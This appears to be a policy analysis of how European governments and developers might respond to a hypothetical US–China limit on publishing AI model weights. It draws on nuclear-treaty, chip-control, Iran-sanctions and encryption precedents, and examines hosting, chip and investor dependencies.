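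On November 15 ten countries endorsed the resulting San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. None is an EU member. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but left open how they would carry out their commitments.

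China objected to the San Francisco Declaration even though the EU did not sign it. The declaration does not name China, but the state-run Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of forming an exclusive circle to blockade the AI supply chain.

EU governments accepted an American initiative while it was loose, but held back when it might have affected their own laws. Britain, which has no AI Act to protect, signed both times. The United States had attached no penalty to refusing, so EU governments had a freedom that the Dutch did not have over ASML.

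### How far the precedent applies to model weights

Europe followed US chip controls late and in part, mostly because US law could reach the company concerned. Some of the same pressure could work on AI developers. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, and the US government could treat a model trained on American-designed chips as a foreign product of American technology, as the withdrawn export rule of January 2025 did for some closed models. It could also refuse to let Nvidia sell more chips to a developer that ignored a release limit. Another bill attached to the defence package would make such a refusal easier to enforce by requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

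The Netherlands risked Chinese retaliation whenever it complied with US requests on chip controls. If China and the US agreed to limit AI releases, European governments would have less to fear from complying, and might face pressure from both countries if they did not.

The Dutch controls depended on conditions that do not exist for open weights. One company, ASML, made the chipmaking machines, and one government could license their export, whereas several European organisations can already train a model worth publishing. ASML also keeps some influence over an EUV machine after the sale, because the machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs regular servicing. A developer has no such influence over weights it has published.

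Delay is also a much bigger problem for limits on model weights than for limits on chipmaking machines. While the Dutch government spent 11 months writing a rule, China bought more machines, but the ones ASML had not yet shipped stayed in the Netherlands. Mistral released Large 4 as a free download 23 days after its public preview. If a European government took 11 months to apply a release limit, a developer could publish a model long before the rule restricting it took effect.

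## How has Europe treated earlier rules made by others?

France refused to sign the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. West Germany signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons but took more than five years to ratify it. Both treaties grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they are closer precedents for a US–China release limit than the Dutch chip controls, which followed pressure from the United States alone. European governments tried to keep their companies trading with Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018, but the large companies left.

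### France and the test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. All three countries had already carried out many atmospheric tests. A French brochure from about 1966, put online by the human rights group ICAAD, counts 195 atmospheric explosions by the United States, 141 by the Soviet Union, 21 by Britain and four by France. When the treaty was signed, France had an atomic bomb but no hydrogen bomb, and its government had decided in 1962 to build a new test range in Polynesia.

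President Charles de Gaulle announced France's refusal a week before the signing. Time's *Cold War* reports his sarcastic remark that the agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He argued that France would lose its security and independence without its own nuclear weapons. He also rejected a non-aggression pact that the Americans, British and Soviets were discussing, because France would not accept an arrangement made "above her head".

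The French Foreign Ministry's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963) gave French diplomats a fuller argument. The ministry said that the treaty did not destroy or limit any weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep improving theirs through underground tests and build as many as they liked, so the treaty would mainly preserve their lead. The ministry added that France was planning far fewer tests than either of them, and that the treaty could not stop a determined country from building a bomb. The French finance minister made much the same complaint in 2026 about Amodei's call to slow frontier AI.

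The complaint was fair in 1963, but France could still have signed the treaty. It was already testing underground in the Sahara and could have continued there or elsewhere, though testing only underground would have made it harder to develop large weapons.

The Americans tried to win French cooperation. John F. Kennedy's letter to de Gaulle that July referred to possible nuclear assistance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. *Time* reported that in return France would have had to accept some form of shared control over its deterrent. De Gaulle was not interested because he wanted weapons that did not depend on the Americans. A government that values open models for the independence they give it may also have little interest in an offer of access to closed American ones.

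France carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, including its first hydrogen bomb in 1968. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which told it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on them while the case was pending. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and tested again that summer and the next. It then moved its tests underground but never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

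France also stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it said it would behave as if it had signed. It tested that promise in 1976 by agreeing to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, then backed out in 1978 under American pressure. France joined the treaty in 1992, when it no longer had to give up anything important to do so. The treaty lets any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep its weapons, and France had exploded its first in 1960.

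In the terms used for release limits, France mostly ignored the test ban, and the sale to Pakistan came closer to undercutting the later treaty. Most other European countries signed the test ban quickly. Time's *France* quotes de Gaulle mocking countries that had agreed because "they lack the means to carry out the tests". He had a point, since signing shows little about a government's willingness to hold back if it couldn't have run the tests anyway.

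### West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but many of its leaders still disliked the treaty.

In December 1966 the West German government received the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which American and Soviet negotiators had already settled. Hughes, who ran the US State Department's intelligence bureau, explained the West German reaction to the secretary of state in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). West German politicians and industrialists said that the treaty would hold back their civilian nuclear industry and that inspectors from communist countries could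 steal industrial secrets. Hughes thought the deeper objections were political, because many West Germans suspected a deal behind their backs and feared permanent inferiority to Britain and France. He also agreed with the US embassy that some critics seemed to want to keep the option of a German bomb.

The government chose to bargain. In April 1967 its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, told parliament that the treaty must protect civilian nuclear power, be clearly linked to disarmament, preserve West Germany's security and leave room for European unification. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973) contains the government's own account of what it achieved, some of it with other countries.

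| What West Germany wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| Freedom to develop civilian nuclear power | A right to peaceful use, and a promise to share equipment and knowledge |
| A role for Euratom, the European nuclear community, in inspections | Permission for several countries to make one joint agreement with the IAEA |
| Time to negotiate that agreement | Removal of a clause that would have imposed IAEA inspections automatically if talks ran late |
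| Fair competition for its industry | American and British promises to let inspectors into their own civilian plants |
| Room for a future European nuclear force | A US statement that a federal European state could inherit a member's weapons |
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | A duty to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline |

West Germany got valuable concessions on industry and inspections but little on disarmament, and the basic division between countries with and without nuclear weapons did not change.

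Even so, the governing coalition could not agree to sign. One American diplomat found no supporter of the treaty among the country's top 50 or 60 politicians and officials, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, threatened to end his party's alliance with the chancellor's party. West Germany's ambassador to NATO thought NATO would benefit if the treaty failed. Brandt argued that the credibility of West Germany's détente with the East depended on joining. He signed in November 1969, soon after becoming chancellor.

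Time's *World* explains that the Soviet Union was waiting for West Germany to commit itself before completing its own ratification. This gave West Germany considerable influence over a treaty it had not written, because the treaty's drafters particularly wanted to prevent a German bomb.

The government kept some of this influence after signing. It attached a statement, reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), that it would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on inspections. It acted with Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which had adopted the same position in July 1968. The five countries wanted the work of Euratom's existing inspectors to count as equal to the IAEA's.

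Euratom and the IAEA settled the matter in 1973. Under the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA verified their findings, partly through its own inspections. West Germany ratified the treaty on May 2, 1975, and the inspection agreement took effect in 1977, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

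Switzerland, now the home of Apertus, was also slow to join the treaty. In October 1969, the British foreign secretary still listed it among the European countries that had not signed (Hansard (1969)). It signed a month later and ratified in 1977.

West Germany's conduct suggests that a European government with a developer close to a release limit could accept the limit in principle while negotiating over who runs the tests. France had similar bargaining power in 1963 but used it to stay outside the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

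### The Blocking Statute and INSTEX

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Britain, France, Germany and the EU helped negotiate the deal. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, some of which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/1100* (2018) lists what those companies could lose, including loans from American banks, US government contracts and foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction. Foreign banks could also lose the accounts at American banks that they use for dollar payments.

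The EU responded with the Blocking Statute, a 1996 law it had first adopted against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The law forbids European companies from obeying the sanctions it lists and lets them sue for any damage those sanctions cause. On August 7, 2018, the EU added the restored Iran sanctions to the list.

The law had large gaps. A company could ask permission to comply with the American sanctions, according to Hogan Lovells' *The updated version of the EU blocking regulation enters into force* (2018). The European Commission's *Guidance Note* (2018) left enforcement to national authorities and courts. A company could also leave Iran for commercial reasons, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it had actually left because it feared the United States.

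Most large companies left Iran. The French oil company Total had agreed in 2017 to develop part of Iran's biggest gas field. A week after Trump's announcement, it said it would withdraw unless the United States gave it a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, but the company had spent less than €40 million on the project. Daimler and PSA, the maker of Peugeot, suspended their plans in Iran. PSA sold no cars in the United States but depended on international banks. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, cut off several Iranian banks that November.

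Deutsche Telekom, whose group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch. The bank sued under the Blocking Statute. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company need not normally explain why it ends a contract, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. The court also told national judges to consider whether enforcing the statute would cost the company too much, which helped the companies with the most to lose in the United States.

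Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX in January 2019 to let companies trade with Iran without banks moving money into or out of the country. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and a French importer buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm. The importer pays the German company through INSTEX, and the hospital pays the farm through an Iranian counterpart.

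This only works if Europe and Iran buy roughly equal amounts from each other. European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled its remaining waivers. Europe then sold Iran far more than it bought, so European importers owed Iran too little to cover what Iran owed European exporters.

INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood-treatment medication in March 2020. The EU and Iran traded about €21 billion of goods in 2017, so the sale equalled less than 15 minutes of trade at that year's pace.

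The shareholders, by then ten European governments, closed INSTEX in 2023. Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran in *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), saying it had blocked every later proposal for political reasons. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* puts most of the blame on Europe. Its author, who helped write the first public proposal for such a company, describes reluctant finance ministries and junior staff who knew little about trade. Iran's obstruction may explain why there was no second transaction, but not why Total and the others left in 2018, before INSTEX existed.

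Mistral might therefore obey a US–China limit even if European governments ignored it, because it has American investors and uses American chips. But Mistral would lose more by complying than Total did, since it would be giving up one of its main selling points rather than one project in a small market. A university with no American revenue would have less to fear than Mistral, although it too would need chips.

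### Where the comparisons fail

De Gaulle had to publicly defend his refusal to stop nuclear tests, and he had to pay for them. A French president who wanted to ignore a limit on AI releases could do nothing and let Mistral publish its model, because publishing a model, unlike testing a nuclear weapon, doesn't require a government decision.

Governments can also trace nuclear tests more easily than model releases. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive material that other countries can detect, and very few countries can cause one. A model's publisher can be harder to identify, because someone could fine-tune a model in private and post it over BitTorrent under a false name. Mistral would put its name on a release, so the problem is worse for leaks and altered copies than for its main products.

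A single country staying outside the rules also does much more harm when the rules cover model weights. French nuclear tests did not give anyone else a bomb, and the 1963 treaty still moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. A single European release above a limit would let anyone download the model. The French Foreign Ministry could reassure its critics in 1963 that few countries had the money and technology for a nuclear weapons industry, but many companies could afford to repeat the training of the larger Apertus model.

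West Germany could bargain for years without endangering anyone because it was not building a bomb in the meantime. If recent trends continue, a European open model could within a year pass a limit frozen at the level of the best closed model of January 2027. AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make and leave physical traces. AI inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but not the copies of a model file.

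European governments would probably be less likely to resist a US–China limit than the Iran case suggests. With Iran, they were defending an agreement they had negotiated and the UN Security Council had endorsed, and China was on their side. They would have less reason to shield a developer from penalties that both Washington and Beijing supported. But the sanctions that drove Total out of Iran were already in American law. The United States has no comparable law that punishes a foreign company for publishing its own model weights, so a European developer would not yet know what it risked.

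## Could Europe host releases that a US–China deal bans?

A US–China limit would not bind anyone in Europe, so a model above the limit could still be released there, in some cases for less than $1 million of computing. But most ways of doing this depend on an American company, usually Nvidia for chips or Hugging Face for hosting. The US government could make such releases slower and less convenient, but it probably could not prevent all of them.

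### Four routes

| Route | What it needs | European law that matters most | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation: a restricted developer moves to Europe | Skilled people, investors and rented chips | Immigration law, then the AI Act | The US government, through rules on its citizens or on chips |
| Republication: a European body posts weights that their developer may not publish | A copy of the file and somewhere to put it | Trade secrets law | The original developer, if it gets to court before the file spreads |
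| Adaptation: a European firm fine-tunes or compresses a foreign model | A strong base model, good training examples and a few hundred chips | Criminal law on hacking tools | Prosecutors, or foreign developers who stop publishing base models |
| Home-grown release: a European developer publishes its own model | Thousands of chips and tens of millions of dollars | The AI Act | The Commission, the home government or, slowly, the US government through chip exports |

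Relocating to Europe would be easier for an American developer than for a Chinese one. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), aimed the rule at data centres in third countries. If Moonshot opened a Paris subsidiary, a French data centre might need a US licence for the chips it rented to that subsidiary. Former Moonshot engineers who started an independent French company would probably avoid this problem.

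A European host would need a copy of the weights to republish a model. The three hypothetical limits cover only unpublished weights, so the copy would have to come from a leak, a theft or a developer that wanted someone else to publish it. Meta's LLaMA leaked onto BitTorrent in 2023, about a week after Meta began offering it to selected researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model, and Arthur Mensch suggested that the uploader credit the company. EU law lets a developer sue anyone who publishes its trade secrets knowing that somebody obtained them unlawfully, but a court order cannot recall copies that have already spread.

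If an American developer deliberately sent its weights to a European partner, the US government could treat the transfer as an export. Lawfare considers export law easiest to apply to weights, because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department has formally repealed the January 2025 rule that controlled some closed weights (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026), but the department can still act against individual companies. The June order to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

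Adaptation is the most likely of the four because it requires little, and companies already do it openly. According to *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026), from the Chinese state news site 国际在线, Clément Delangue said the Chinese model that helped his staff after the July break-in was a derivative that Nvidia had republished. Public institutes also have some of the skills. CSCS says the Swiss team made Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models, by distilling a larger model and storing weights in fewer bits.

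A firm that adapts a model will usually stay far below the AI Act's threshold for becoming a provider, so criminal law may matter more. French law punishes anyone who supplies a program designed or specially adapted for hacking, unless they have a legitimate reason such as research or computer security. That exception should cover a model made for defenders. A developer that trained a model mainly to break into networks and released it to everyone would find the exception harder to claim.

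Adaptation would become less useful over time, because a release limit would cut off new base models. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* warns that Chinese developers could withhold their best models even without such a limit.

Releasing a model built in Europe is the most expensive option, but it depends least on anyone else's model. Mistral is the only clear candidate to do this, and the Commission would probably know about the model before it came out.

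### Hugging Face is an American company

Hugging Face is legally an American company, although three Frenchmen founded it and half its employees are in Paris (Ossowski, 2026, *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*). Its *Terms of Service* (2022) identify it as a Delaware corporation, send disputes to courts in New York City and require users to comply with US export controls and sanctions. They also let the company remove content at its sole discretion.

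Hugging Face stores files in the United States unless an organisation pays for a plan that offers European storage, according to its *Storage Regions on the Hub*. European storage speeds up downloads and helps companies comply with privacy law. It would not protect a banned model, because an American court can order an American company to delete a file wherever it is stored.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. On December 4 it still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to models from every developer,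 but an export order would override that promise. The sale may also make Hugging Face more cautious, because Nvidia needs US government licences to sell advanced chips to China.

By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a milder rule that would let US companies host foreign open models, including French ones, only with US safety certification.

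Hugging Face could challenge such an order. Sharma doubts that a full ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that Congress's restrictions so far apply only to what the government buys or uses. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include protections for speech, whether or not weights count as speech. But a lawsuit could take years, and few companies would risk penalties for a single model in the meantime.

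France has little power over the parent company. Its rules on foreign takeovers cover entities under French law, according to guidelines from the French economy ministry (2025). *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* (2026) finds that the ministry could examine the Paris subsidiary at most, while the platform and its files belong to the American company.

French prosecutors have more power over people in France. In 2024 police near Paris arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, in an investigation into crimes by its users. The European Commission can also demand that Hugging Face follow EU rules on illegal content. In July 2026 it was examining a report about tools on the site for making sexual images (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). These powers could help a European government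 take a model down, but not keep one up if the United States had ordered its removal.

Even a platform willing to remove banned models would miss some copies. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Many were still there in November, after the company had removed one marketed for cyberattacks. A banned model would be harder to find if the uploader renamed it and left off such labels.

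### Publishing without Hugging Face

Software for open models usually looks for files at Hugging Face's address. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* notes that this default address is written into the software library. But users can change it with one setting, and people in China already use mirrors, sites that keep copies of Hugging Face's files.

A European developer could also host its own file. At four bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. If 10,000 people downloaded it, the developer would have to send

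10,000 × 500 = 5 million gigabytes.

Serving 5 million gigabytes of downloads would cost $250,000 at five cents per gigabyte, a typical large-volume price at an American cloud company. Some European hosts charge about €1 per thousand gigabytes, which would reduce the cost to about €5,000. Distributing the files over BitTorrent would cost the developer almost nothing.

A French-owned host would not have to obey an American order about a file on its French servers, although one with American customers or a US subsidiary might comply anyway. If it did, the developer could move the file within a day.

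Removal from Hugging Face, the main download site, would still greatly reduce ordinary use of a banned model, though it would reduce use by determined attackers much less. Many businesses would not install a 500-gigabyte file from an unfamiliar site, and a criminal could circulate a fake version with malicious code added. The developer could publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which careful users would check to confirm they had the right one.

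### American chips, clouds and capital

No European company makes a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training a large language model. For now, the United States allows sales to most of Europe. The November rule added licence requirements for five countries, all outside Europe. The January 2025 rule, since repealed, would have capped chip sales to Switzerland and several EU members, including Poland and Austria, but not to France, Germany or Britain. A future US administration could divide Europe in the same way to punish a country that hosted banned releases.

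A ban on new chips would take effect slowly, because Europe would keep the chips it has. Mistral's computing project, announced in 2025, uses 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell*. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Large 4, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks. Cutting off the supply of chips in 2027 would hardly affect a model already in training, but it could leave Mistral far behind two years later.

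A small developer that doesn't own machines has to rent them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, and all three must follow American law in their European data centres. Mistral and smaller European companies also rent out chips, so a team that lost its Amazon account could rent from them instead, though perhaps not at short notice.

American investors are just as hard to avoid. For example, AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded in Paris after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, the largest seed round (a company's earliest major fundraising) in European history. Its investors included the American firms Bezos Expeditions, Greycroft and Nvidia. An investor cannot normally veto a release on its own, but a start-up that needs another round next year will listen to its investors. A European government could try to shield the company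 with the Blocking Statute, but it did little to keep large companies in Iran.

American law can also apply to Americans abroad. Since October 2022, US export rules have required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the equipment is foreign. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. No similar rule bars Americans from helping a French company publish weights. If Congress or the Commerce Department included such a rule in a release limit, Mistral might have to keep its American staff off the project, and an all-American team in Paris would have to stop.

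### What Europe is doing about it

In June 2026, a US government order showed Europeans how quickly they could lose access to American models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, said in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) that Europe had always known it depended on American technology but had never really felt it. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The US government withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

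The Commission had already published a plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on June 3. It covers cloud computing, AI, chips and open source. As part of the same effort, the Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Margarida Silva, a researcher at the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, told Soares and Jahangir that the law is meant to increase demand for European-controlled cloud services and triple the EU's computing capacity. Parliament and the member states must approve the act before it can take effect.

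The Commission also wants to build AI gigafactories, very large data centres that European companies and researchers could use. In 2025 it planned up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if each chip ran only as fast as the older ones the Apertus team used, one site could perform 10^26 operations in less than six weeks. A start-up that won enough time there could train a model without renting computing power from an American company.

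Progress so far is modest. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had not reduced its dependence in practice. In October, Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) found that the EU was still short of chips, infrastructure and home-grown models. The new data centres will probably contain Nvidia chips too. The measures could help with hosting and rented computing by giving Europe more control over who uses a data centre and where a file is stored, but Europe will still depend on American chip suppliers for years.

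### Switzerland and Britain

A developer who wanted to avoid the AI Act might consider Zurich or London.

| | EU (France) | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law on AI models | AI Act | None | None |
| Planned legislation | A review of the compute threshold | Changes to existing laws, with a draft due by the end of 2026 | A law on the most powerful models, promised in 2024 |
| Regulator that can withdraw a model under AI law | The Commission | None | None |
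| Criminal law on hacking tools | Yes, with an exception for legitimate reasons | Yes, if the supplier knows or must assume criminal use | Yes, if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it likely |

In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adjust Swiss laws where necessary, rather than copy the AI Act. The convention mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not restrict the publication of weights.

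Britain relies on existing regulators and on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a separate bill in 2025 to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without government support. The government did propose making it a crime to possess or supply a model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, which shows that Parliament can write a law about a model file when it agrees on the harm.

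The legal advantage of leaving the EU is smaller than the table suggests. A Swiss developer would still have to follow the AI Act unless it blocked visitors from the EU, its nearest customers. Anyone who released a hacking model in London would also risk prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act if they believed criminals were likely to use it, and a public warning from the AI Security Institute would make that belief hard to deny.

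### A team leaves for Paris

Suppose limit A is in force and bars an American laboratory from publishing a model it has finished. Six researchers who oppose the limit decide to release an equally capable model from Europe.

1. **They resign.** They can't take the weights, because that would be theft, and the US can prosecute its own citizens for stealing trade secrets even when they do it abroad. They can take their general skills. California law makes most non-compete agreements void, although duties of confidentiality continue.
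2. **They settle in Europe.** France offers multi-year residence permits to skilled workers and founders. Switzerland limits new permits for workers from outside Europe to about 8,500 a year, so Zurich could be slower for the Americans among them.
3. **They raise money.** LeCun's success shows that investors will back a famous researcher in Paris. The team would have to explain how it planned to earn money from a model it gave away, and why its American backers should accept the political risk.
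4. **They get computing power.** Training a model on the scale of Large 4 takes about 3,800 chips for 60 days, or 5.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that is $22 million, without salaries or failed experiments.
5. **They train and test the model.** They need thousands of good practice tasks, which are among the things they could not take with them. If they passed 10^25 operations, they would also have to notify the Commission.
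6. **They publish.** If Hugging Face refused the file, they could use a French host and BitTorrent.

The team could save a lot at step 4 by adapting an open model. Training one with 50 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens of hacking practice takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11) = 6 × 10^22 operations.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. At a tenth of the speed assumed for Large 4, the job would take about 215,000 chip-hours, or 256 chips for five weeks, and cost about $860,000. This much training might be enough if the best open model was already close to the limit, but not if it was a year behind.

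The project is most likely to fail by losing its staff or its computing power, and the release itself is the easiest step. A US rule on American citizens could stop the work even after the team had moved to Europe, and a cloud company could cancel the team's rented computing halfway through training.

The team might also gain little time, because setting up a company, raising money and training a large model could take a year. If the limit had been frozen at the level of the best closed model in January 2027, Mistral might pass it by the end of that year anyway. The researchers could pass the limit sooner by applying for jobs at Mistral, which already has chips, lawyers and customers. If a release limit does draw people to Europe, many of them will probably come by taking jobs at companies like Mistral.

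### Would Europe attract such releases?

The best argument that Europe would host banned releases comes from the history of encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, so developers moved the work elsewhere. Supporters of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, exported its source code as printed books, which were legal, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Debian, a free operating system, kept its encryption software on a separate server in the Netherlands. In 1999 the German government helped pay for GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP. The United States relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

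Developers of open models could have what encryption developers had, which was countries where they could publish legally, a large group of users and at least one supportive European government. They might also gain staff from a limit, because European researchers who lost access to their employer's best model would have good reason to go home. The June order required a licence before Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the two models, and the exemption for them came two weeks later. After the order, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, proposed attracting Anthropic to the EU with legal certainty, market access and capital.

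But someone could write encryption software such as PGP on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs thousands of American chips and the backing of a large company or a government. Those backers have more to lose than a few volunteers. Governments also disagreed about encryption. France required authorisation for strong encryption until 1999, but developers could work in more lenient countries such as Germany. Being the lenient country would be riskier under a release limit that both the United States and China supported. A European government that welcomed banned releases would have to justify them to both countries, and to the victims if attackers used a released model to shut down a hospital.

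The companies with the best models have little reason to move. Anthropic is unlikely to accept Austria's offer, according to The Decoder, partly because of how the Trump administration might retaliate. A release limit would not affect its closed models anyway. Chinese companies that release open-weight models have the most to gain from moving to Europe, but the November chip rule makes it hard for their subsidiaries to work there.

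Europe seems more likely to attract individual researchers and adapted models than whole laboratories. The encryption precedent applies best to small teams that improve an existing model, because they need the least hardware. It applies much less to frontier training.

No AI developer is known to have moved to Europe to escape a limit on releases, which is unsurprising because the US and China have no joint limit. Well-known researchers left American companies to start AMI Labs and Mistral in Paris, but neither company was a response to a ban on publishing weights.
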